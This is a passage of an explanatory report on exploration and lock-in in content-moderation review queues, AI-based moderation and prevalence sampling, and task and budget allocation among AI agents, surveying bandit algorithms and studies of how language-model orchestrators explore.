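Reviewing text posts instead of videos is the right choice for the posts currently waiting. An unreviewed text post loses an average of 0.5 per period for 10,000 periods, or 5,000 in total, while reviewing a video can save at most 1,000. But without any labels for videos, the system can't determine that most of them are harmful, so it leaves them all up. This loses an average of 0.95 per period for each video, compared with 0.05 if it removed them all, a difference of 900 over a video's lifetime.

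In an ordinary bandit problem, UCB1 returns to every neglected option because the option's exploration bonus keeps growing. In a moderation queue, the optimistic estimate of a review's value can't exceed the harm that the one video would cause. The estimate doesn't include the label's value for thousands of later videos. For a similar case with even shorter-lived videos, Lykouris and Weng prove that the probability that reviewers never see a video is at least 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of periods.

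### One learning post at a time

Their remedy, OLBACID, adds a small separate queue for posts whose labels would improve later decisions:

1. When a post arrives, the system leaves it up or removes it according to the average harm seen so far in posts of that type.
2. It calculates a confidence interval for the type's true average, where positive values mean harmful and negative values mean harmless.
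3. If the interval extends below −γ and above +γ, the system can't be sure which decision is better. It puts the post in the learning queue, provided that queue is empty.
4. Otherwise, it uses the optimistic rule to decide whether the post should join the ordinary queue.
5. Reviewers always take the post in the learning queue first.

The margin γ keeps the system from studying small differences. If the interval is narrow enough that the loss from a wrong decision would be less than γ per period, more labels aren't worth the delay. Uncertainty alone determines which posts qualify for this exploration, so it isn't random.

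The learning queue can hold only one post because that post has absolute priority. At the start, almost every type is uncertain, so without a limit the queue could fill with hundreds of posts, which reviewers would have to clear before doing any ordinary reviews. With a limit of one, the system also receives each label before it admits the next post, so it can stop as soon as it has enough labels.

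Delays grow quickly when reviewers are nearly fully occupied. In one of the QUEST simulations, moving a queue to another review centre raised the share of time reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time to finish a job rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 seconds.

A limit of one post at a time doesn't cap the learning queue's share of reviews. If another uncertain post arrives as soon as the last review ends, learning can take up most of the reviewers' time. This is usually temporary, because the uncertainty ends once reviewers have labeled enough posts. Under the paper's formula, around 100 labels would resolve the uncertainty about videos, out of about 50,000 reviews in the simulation.

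But a type that is harmful exactly half the time, like the text posts, would need about 1.8 million labels to bring its interval within the margin, so it could keep entering the learning queue throughout the simulation. This does little harm in the example, where text posts should get most of the reviews anyway, but it could waste time on short-lived posts that are evenly split between harmful and harmless.

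#### How much the algorithm can lose

Regret in this model is the average loss per period above that of an idealised plan. The plan knows each type's average harm and has the same number of reviewers, but the posts it selects get reviewed without waiting. In the simplest case, OLBACID's average regret is at most of the order of

√(Kℓ) + Kℓ/√T,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of congestion, which remains however much the system learns. The second is the cost of learning, which shrinks towards zero as the system keeps running.

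By comparison, relying entirely on the AI or sending every post to reviewers can produce regret proportional to ℓ. If posts stay relevant four times as long, that regret quadruples, while the congestion term in OLBACID's bound only doubles. Lykouris and Weng prove that, even with known averages, every fixed deterministic rule has regret of at least √ℓ/6 in at least one case.

Real posts don't fall neatly into two types. A further version therefore describes each post by d numerical features and assumes that expected harm is a linear function of them, so a label for one post provides information about similar ones. It also divides the types into G groups that take about the same time to review. Its average regret is at most of the order of

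√(Gℓ) + ℓ × (Δ + d√(G/T)),

where Δ measures how much review speeds differ within a group. The number of types no longer appears. However, more features make learning slower, and poor grouping leaves a loss that never disappears.

#### The simulation results

Lykouris and Weng ran the text and video example for 100,000 periods. The optimistic rule reviewed no videos, so every video stayed up. On average, roughly 38,000 videos would arrive in that time, about 36,000 of them harmful. OLBACID detected early on that videos were usually harmful, and its regret was much lower.

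The learning queue was most useful when videos stayed relevant for an intermediate length of time. If their lifetime was very short, leaving them up did little damage. If it was close to that of text posts, the optimistic rule reviewed some videos without help.

A separate simulation tested BACID with known averages while the number of reviewers rose and fell. Its regret stayed close to zero, but rules that ignored queue length did much worse as posts stayed relevant longer.

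These tests used artificial posts and perfect reviewers. The average harm of each type of post also never changed, so OLBACID could safely stop collecting labels once its estimates were certain enough. On a real platform, a harmless type of post can become harmful after the system has stopped collecting labels for it. Meta's bandit handles this better because it gradually discounts old reviews, but it lacks a separate queue for labels that would improve later automatic decisions. A platform could combine the two by letting OLBACID's confidence intervals widen again as labels age.

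### When random exploration can stop

In *Algorithm for Contextual Queueing Bandits with Rate-Optimal Queue Length Regret*, Bae and Lee (2026) study a different problem, in which a system has to learn which server is best at which job. In each round, the system sends one waiting job to one server, and the job either finishes or stays in the queue. They measure regret as the expected difference between the queue's length at the end and its length under a policy based on every server's true success rates.

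Earlier algorithms for this problem kept making random choices until the end. Bae and Lee use three phases:

1. At first, whenever a new job arrives, the system sends it to a random server.
2. It then makes such random choices less often and otherwise follows a UCB rule.
3. After a cutoff, it follows only the UCB rule.

Stopping helps because the queue can recover from early mistakes. In the model, some server can always finish jobs faster than they arrive, so an extra job left over from a bad choice eventually clears, unless the choice comes just before the end. The best previous guarantee had final regret shrinking at least as fast as 1/T^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The new method improves this to 1/√T, and Bae and Lee prove that no method can beat that rate in general. Running 16 times as long cuts the old bound by half and the new one by three-quarters.

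The theory places the cutoff close to the end of a very long run. The experiments lasted 2,000 rounds, and the cutoff came after 30% of them. With the spare capacity assumed in the experiments, the formula would put the cutoff more than 97,000 rounds before the end, which is longer than the whole run, so the proof doesn't cover them. The new method and an earlier one that never stops exploring had the lowest final regret of the methods compared.

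The result could help a platform decide which reviewers should handle which posts, provided the reviewers' abilities stay much the same. It gives little reason to stop sampling posts that classifiers rate as safe, because every job in the model stays in the queue until a server finishes it, whereas a moderation system may never check a post it leaves up. Makhijani and colleagues also say that Facebook's workload changed over time and didn't match its reviewing capacity, which conflicts with the assumptions behind the cutoff.

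### AI as the reviewer

Since these studies, large platforms have begun to hand the review itself to AI. In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on outside companies for moderation, RTÉ reported. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the replacements as tools built on large language models. People would still handle decisions such as account appeals and reports to the police, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*.

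By June, Meta said that AI did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). Its target for certain formats is more than 90% by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. TikTok is also moving to AI-first moderation and cutting human moderators (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

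An AI reviewer can check far more posts than human reviewers can, which makes exploration easier and makes it less likely that some queues get too little review. But if its decisions also serve as labels, the classifiers can learn its mistakes. If it misreads a slang word in one language as a threat, sending it more posts that contain the word, even at random, only repeats the wrong label. The patrol model had the same problem when officers recorded incidents differently in different districts.

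*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises Guardian interviews in which Meta employees described errors of this sort. They said the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and wrongly removed posts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average across all languages can improve while results in one language get worse.

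### Measuring what the queues miss

To find out what its classifiers miss, a platform needs to sample from all posts, including those the classifiers didn't flag. Many platforms publish a "proactive rate", the share of the violating posts they acted on that they found before a user reported them. For example, if a platform removes 100 posts and found 97 of them before a user reported them, its rate is 97% whether it missed ten other harmful posts or 10,000. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) acknowledges this limit and calls prevalence the most important measure.

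Prevalence is the fraction of all views that went to violating content:

prevalence = views of violating posts / views of all posts.

A platform can estimate how often people see violating content by choosing views at random and checking the posts that were seen. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. The sample can include content that no classifier detected and nobody reported.

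Violations are rare, so a plain random sample finds few of them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a more efficient system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It gives each post a chance of selection proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant).

The constant gives every post that someone viewed that day a nonzero chance of being selected. A language model then labels the selected posts, and inverse-probability weighting removes the effect of choosing risky posts more often. The classifier's score affects how precise the estimate is but never serves as the label.

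In an invented example, a platform has one million views in a day. Posts with a risk score of 0.9 get 10,000 views, half of them of violating content. Posts with a score of 0.01 get the other 990,000, of which 0.1% are violating. The true prevalence is about 0.6%. In a sample of 1,000, ignoring the small constant, about 476 selections come from the high-risk posts and 524 from the rest. Around 24% of the sample is violating, but each high-risk selection represents only 21 views, while each low-risk one represents about 1,890. Weighting each selection by the number of views it represents gives an estimate of 0.6% on average.

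Weighting reduces the standard error from about 0.24 percentage points with a plain sample to 0.14. Most of the remaining error comes from violations the classifier missed. On about 59% of days, the sample would contain none of them, and the estimate would be about 0.5%. Finding one would raise the estimate by 0.19 points. A platform that wants to know how much its classifier misses would have to combine many days or sample more low-risk posts.

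Pinterest can use the same sample to estimate prevalence by country, content age or where on the site people saw the content. If a moderation team finds that prevalence is rising in one language while the queue for that language remains short, it has evidence that the classifiers are missing posts in that language. It could then give the language a larger share of reviews. The sample won't identify most of the harmful posts, and those that few people see have little effect on estimated prevalence.

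Prevalence sampling removes the classifiers' influence over which posts the platform examines, but it still depends on correct labels. If the labeller correctly identifies a fraction r of violations and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless content, the measured prevalence is

r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence).

With a true prevalence of 0.1%, r at 90% and f at 0.1%, the formula gives about 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. A platform that knows r and f can reverse the formula to recover the true prevalence. Dobi and colleagues estimate both by comparing the language model's decisions with people's on a random part of the sample.

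Changes in labelling can also look like changes in content. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appears to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the increase to changes in reviewer training and procedures, which affected how people labelled the samples. It also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. If the AI that labels the sample misses the same kinds of posts as the AI that moderates the site, the published figure could stay low while people continue to see those posts.

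## Task assignment among AI agents

When several AI agents work on one job, an orchestrator, which may be an ordinary program or a language model, divides the work among them. It usually learns how good an agent is only from the tasks it gives that agent, so it has the same one-sided feedback as a lender.

Suppose an orchestrator has two coding agents, and A completes 80% of its tasks while B completes 60% (invented figures). The orchestrator always picks the agent with the higher reputation, calculated as (successes + 1)/(tasks + 2). Both agents start at one half. A gets the first task and fails, so its reputation falls to one third. B then gets a task and succeeds, so its reputation rises to two thirds. As in the earlier example of lock-in, A's reputation can't change unless it gets another task, and there is only about a 4% chance that B's reputation ever falls below A's. If it doesn't,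 the orchestrator never uses A again and completes about 200 fewer tasks in every 1,000 than it would with A.

An orchestrator can also get stuck on one line of work. If its first approach to a research question gives a partial result, it may keep assigning agents to extend that result and learn nothing about the approaches it skipped.

Exploration can involve much less loss here than in lending. An orchestrator can often give the same task to a second agent, compare the answers and give the user the better one, whereas a lender can't find out how a refused loan would have turned out. Duplicating a task takes extra computing time and doesn't work for actions such as sending an email.

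### Reputation with an exploration bonus

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, propose a design called Dynamic Reputation Filtering. A core agent chooses among task agents, which all start with a reputation of 0.5. Each round runs as follows:

1. The agents that want to take part submit a price.
2. The core agent scores each one by combining its reputation and its price, then adding the bonus that UCB1 gives to options with few trials.
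3. The agents with the highest scores each propose a solution.
4. They rate one another's solutions, and ratings from agents with better reputations count for more.
5. An agent's reputation rises if its combined rating reaches a threshold for the task and falls if it doesn't.
6. The core agent pays them and starts another round, unless it has spent the total budget.

An agent whose reputation reaches 0.9 counts as trustworthy and skips further reputation checks. The 0.9 threshold can't be an entry requirement, because every agent starts at 0.5 and none would ever qualify. An agent that got worse after reaching 0.9 would keep its standing if skipping the checks also means that its ratings no longer count.

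The bonus prevents the lock-in described in the example above. If the orchestrator added the bonus to the two reputations and ignored price, A would get its second task in round 4, even if B had succeeded at both of its tasks. As in UCB1, a bad start never excludes an agent permanently, although the budget may run out before the agent gets another task.

Lou and colleagues intend a failing agent to lose more reputation when its rating is lower, but their formula subtracts 0.1 × rating × reputation. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.025 if it fails with a rating of 0.5, 0.005 with a rating of 0.1, and nothing with a rating of zero. The selection formula also adds an agent's price to its score, which would favour expensive agents. Both may be misprints, but a developer who copied the formulas would get a system that penalises near misses more than worse failures.

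Peer ratings can create a second loop. If the agents with the best reputations share a mistake, they may give low ratings to an agent that avoids it, and giving that agent more trials would only produce more low ratings.

In the tests, every agent ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with a prompt telling it to behave as if it had low, medium or high ability. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and on logic puzzles. DyLAN and Reflexion are earlier agent systems.

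| Test | Agents available | DRF | DyLAN | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 6 | 84.3 | 80.2 | 74.2 |
| HumanEval | 18 | 92.9 | 88.3 | 86.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 6 | 64.6 | 62.5 | 53.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 18 | 70.5 | 66.2 | 60.3 |

DRF did best throughout, but the comparison doesn't show how much the exploration bonus contributed.

### Filtering before exploring

Comparing every agent for every task gets slow when there are many of them. Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony-Coord*, therefore filter the agents first and explore only among those that remain:

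1. The router gives each available agent a score based on how well its description matches the task, how often it has succeeded and how reliably it has responded lately.
2. It keeps the three agents with the highest scores.
3. For each of these, it predicts the reward as a linear function of features such as the match, the agent's current load, its speed and its reputation. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty, a method called LinUCB.
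4. The agent with the highest total gets the task.
5. The system runs the task several times and takes a vote on the answer. The reward depends on whether an agent's output was valid, agreed with the vote and arrived quickly. During training it can also depend on whether the voted answer was correct.

An agent that fails the filter gets no exploration bonus, however long it has gone without work. Its success record can't improve either, because it has no new tasks. It can return if a later task suits its description better, if its reliability score recovers, or if the agents ahead of it get worse. If the tasks stay similar and the leading agents don't get worse, it may stay out permanently.

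Even inside the shortlist, the bonus protects neglected agents less than it does in DRF. LinUCB fits one formula for all agents, so the bonus reflects uncertainty about the features rather than about any particular agent. An untried agent gets only a small bonus if its features resemble those of agents the router has plenty of data on.

Guan and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, but only if the best agent always passes the filter. They tried every agent on each test task and found that a shortlist of three from 20 agents included the best one 81% of the time. The filter's omissions lost an average of 0.063 per task on a scale where a correct answer is worth about 1, or roughly 63 correct answers per 1,000 tasks. Better learning within the shortlist can't recover that loss.

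A longer shortlist didn't raise accuracy. A shortlist of 30 from 100 agents included the best agent 99% of the time, but accuracy was 76%, compared with 86% for a shortlist of three from 20. Guan and colleagues attribute the drop to extra noise in routing. The pool of agents was also five times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shortlist's length.

In a test with five agents and a mix of tasks, the trained router gave them 56%, 24%, 20%, 0% and 0% of the subtasks. The router may have been right to give two agents none, but in a separate check of whether it picked the strongest agent for each type of task, it scored 1.00 out of 1 on maths problems and only 0.70 on medical questions.

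Guan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives accuracy on 100 medical questions.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent | 51% |
| Agent picked at random | 52% |
| UCB without the filter | 73% |
| Filter, then always its top choice | 74% |
| Filter and UCB | 79% |
| Filter and splitting tasks into subtasks, no UCB | 77% |
| All three | 86% |

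With 100 questions, each of these figures has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so chance could explain the five-point gain from adding UCB to the filter. Adding UCB also makes the router learn from results instead of following fixed scores. Testing a greedy router that learned from results but had no exploration bonus would have shown how much exploration itself added.

In a simulation based on the measured speed and failure rates of real models, the router recovered within 69 steps after the researchers degraded a strong agent that it favoured. Its call success rate was 89.3% before the change and 83.7% afterwards. The success rate of a copy that stopped learning at that point fell from 89.7% to 17.0% and never recovered. However, the router would not detect an improvement in an agent that the filter kept out.

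An operator could close this gap by rerunning a few tasks with agents chosen at random from the whole pool. With 20 agents and reruns of 5% of tasks, each agent would get about one trial per 400 tasks, whatever its filter score. The operator would need to judge those trials by something other than the vote because, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, agreement with the majority can reinforce a wrong answer that many agents share.

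*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (Oliver, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses agents by random draw. Each agent has a weight that grows exponentially with its past rewards, minus a penalty if its outputs tend to differ from what the task requires. An agent's chance of selection is its share of the total weight. As with Thompson sampling, this chance never reaches zero but has no fixed minimum.

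Under the theorem's update rule, regret grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds. But that rule uses every agent's reward in every round, whereas an orchestrator that gives a task to one agent receives only that agent's result. It would have to estimate the other agents' rewards, for instance with inverse-probability weighting.

### Dividing a budget among phases

A budget can also be the resource that an orchestrator divides. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, study a coding system that plans a program, breaks it into parts, writes it and then refines it. Before the work starts, a language model estimates how much each phase would gain from more money. The formula for phase i is

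f_i(x) = a_i × (1 − e^(−b_i x)),

where x is the money spent, a_i is the most the phase can contribute and b_i sets how quickly extra spending stops helping. An ordinary algorithm then divides the budget so that the last cent spent in each funded phase adds the same estimated value. The result is a spending cap for each phase.

In a test on 150 coding tasks, the budget was half what the system spent without a limit. ZEBRA kept 94.4% of the unlimited system's quality, compared with 88.1% when a language model divided the budget directly. The 94.4% came from a version that multiplies the phases' contributions, while a version that adds them kept 92.0%.

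ZEBRA did better because it adjusted to the task, giving the refining phase 30–45% of the budget on easy tasks and 60–66% on harder ones. The language model gave that phase about half every time. Separate caps can also waste money, because a phase can't use what another leaves unspent. This left 30.2% of the budget unused under the language model's division and 20.1% under ZEBRA's.

An equal split scored five to six points lower than ZEBRA on the coding tasks but did just as well on a set of questions that required combining several facts. The phases were about equally useful for those questions, so ignoring the estimates did not lower the score.

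These caps aren't hard caps in the sense used so far, because they come from the system's own estimates. A phase can even get nothing. In an example with invented figures, the budget is $0.40, refining has a = 0.8 and b = 5 per dollar, and planning has a = 0.2 and b = 2 per dollar. If refining gets the whole budget, its last cent adds value at a rate of 0.8 × 5 × e^(−2) = 0.54 per dollar. The first cent spent on planning would add only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 per dollar, so under the additive version planning gets no money. If the true value of a for planning were 0.6, its first cent would add 1.2 per dollar, and giving it nothing would be a mistake.

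ZEBRA makes new estimates for each task but doesn't learn from the results, so it can repeat the same error indefinitely. Random errors of around 50% in the estimates lowered the average score by only 1.4 points. When errors of that size tended to go in the same direction, ZEBRA did no better than the language model's direct division.

The headline comparison also leaves out the cost of making the estimates, which was about 29% of total spending at the half budget. With this cost counted against its budget, ZEBRA still won at 80% of unlimited spending. At half, its advantage on the fact-combining questions was no longer statistically significant.

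### Routing under one total budget

*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers a user with a fixed sum to spend on a stream of tasks. For each task, a router picks a language model, but the price is unknown until the answer arrives. The first call that uses up the budget ends the service, so one long answer can leave all later tasks undone.

Their method, ADP-HT, gives each model a score of

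optimistic chance of success − λ × (cautious cost estimate / budget reference for the task).

The optimistic chance includes a UCB bonus, and λ rises after expensive calls. As an invented example, suppose a strong model has an optimistic chance of 0.8 and a cost ratio of 1.5, while a cheap model has a chance of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.2. When λ is 0.1, the strong model wins by 0.65 to 0.58. When λ rises to 0.2, the cheap model wins by 0.56 to 0.50. The budget therefore changes which models get the work, but nothing prevents one model from getting all of it.

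When a model has few past calls, uncertainty raises both the optimistic estimate of its success, which makes another trial more likely, and the cautious estimate of its cost, which makes one less likely. The paper's main theorem limits how far the cost estimate can exceed the true cost, but it doesn't guarantee that a wrongly neglected model will be tried again.

With a budget of $0.025, ADP-HT solved an average of 216.2 maths problems and 85.0 science questions. The best results among the rival methods the researchers ran were 100.8 and 29.8 respectively. The rivals also used forms of UCB, so these gains probably come from better budgeting rather than exploration. Much of the benefit came from ADP-HT's rule for refusing retries. Without it, ADP-HT solved about a third fewer maths problems at a budget of $0.05.

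The researchers also compared ADP-HT with AutoRouter, a commercial service from OpenRouter, on 844 coding problems. With about $0.81 to spend, ADP-HT solved 682 problems, while AutoRouter's cost-saving mode solved 372. Given enough money to attempt every problem, the cost-saving mode solved 732 for $1.62, more than ADP-HT solved at any larger budget. Technical failures affected ADP-HT's runs at those budgets, so the results don't show which router is better when there is more money to spend.

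*BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another budget method, picks a team of models before the work begins. The team must have at least two members, but they can be copies of the same model. The method ranks models by a public leaderboard and gives one higher-ranked model more weight than any number of lower-ranked ones the budget allows. It cut costs by up to 86% with similar accuracy. However, if the leaderboard underrates a model for the user's kind of task, nothing in the team selection would reveal the error.

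| Design | What it limits | Does it limit one option's share? | Does it explore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | Total budget and agents per round | No | Yes, among all willing agents |
| Symphony-Coord | Agents on the shortlist | No | Yes, but only on the shortlist |
| ZEBRA | Total budget and spending per phase | Yes, but the estimates set the limit | No |
| ADP-HT | Total budget and attempts per task | No | Yes, among all models |
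| BAMAS | Total budget | No | Not when choosing models |

None of the five caps an agent's share of the work independently of its estimates of how good the agent is. Like a bank's concentration limit, such a cap could be useful even if the estimates are right, because agents can fail suddenly. If the router in the Symphony-Coord simulation had been limited to giving any agent half the calls, at least half would have been going to other agents when the strong agent got worse. Like any cap, though, this one would always keep some work from the best agent, even while that agent was performing well.

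### Do language models explore without help?

In many systems the orchestrator is a language model that reads the record and decides what to do next. Krishnamurthy and co-authors found in 2024 that language models didn't explore reliably in bandit problems. However, some prompts helped GPT-4, according to *When Greedy Wins* (2025).

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on 64 bandit problems, each with ten options and 50 rounds. An agent picking at random would try nearly all ten options in that time. When the models reasoned step by step before each choice, the smallest still tried only 40% of the options on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without that reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. They usually stopped trying new options after about ten rounds.

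When one option appeared many times in the record, the smallest model also chose it again 96% of the time, even if it had produced poor results. This would be especially harmful in an orchestrator, because an agent that had received many tasks would keep receiving them regardless of its results. The largest model did this only 14% of the time, but it still favoured the best option it had already seen over untried ones.

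The models reasoned correctly 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still picked the greedy option. Training with rewards made them explore more, though still less than they should. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes another remedy, which is to repeatedly retrain a model on its own low-regret decision records.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tests delegation directly by having a language model choose between two other agents 50 times in each of 30 runs. In most runs, almost every task went to the same agent, and in many of those runs it was the worse one. The models committed within the first few rounds and didn't reconsider. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule given the same choice mostly picked the better agent while still occasionally trying the other.

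Results vary widely between models, and larger models aren't always better. In *TextBandit* (2025), the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 chose the best option 89.2% of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter version did so only 37.5% of the time. Results also depend on the instructions. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models given only a general goal often committed early to a worse option, which suggests that they don't infer the need to explore unless the prompt mentions it.

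Most of these tests used small or older models, so they don't show how well the strongest current models explore. But more reasoning doesn't reliably improve exploration. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but how strongly they expressed this intention didn't correlate with how new or rare their choices were. Once the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty, their choices began to match their stated intentions.

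An operator has to check an orchestrator's exploration by counting how often it chose each agent, because reading its reasoning can't show this. In a safer design, the language model describes the tasks and an ordinary program with a known exploration rate chooses the agents.

### Limits in current products

Commercial products often cap total spending or usage. Qin and colleagues say that developer tools and model platforms typically set budgets in dollars or tokens for a monthly or rolling period. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen say that Replit and Base44, which build apps from written descriptions, enforce usage limits but don't work out how to get the best result within those limits.

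Some developers also publish figures for the number of agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites reports from the Chinese company Moonshot that its Kimi K2.5 system could use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and that K2.6 raised these limits to 300 and 4,000. Such a cap limits the size of a job, but the orchestrator could still assign all 300 sub-agents to the same line of work.

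Moonshot trained Kimi's orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Zhang finds that public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes agents working in parallel but doesn't disclose whether the companies trained the coordination this way. Zhang also reviewed 84 papers, systems and benchmarks up to May 2026 and found no method that explicitly used reinforcement learning to teach an orchestrator when to stop.

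None of the experiments described here measured lock-in in a deployed orchestrator. The AutoRouter comparison involved a commercial product, but it measured solved problems and costs, not how well neglected models would have done on the tasks they didn't get. An operator could measure this by rerunning a random sample of tasks with agents the orchestrator has stopped using. For the two coding agents in the opening example, about 40 reruns with A would reveal its advantage over B roughly four times out of five.
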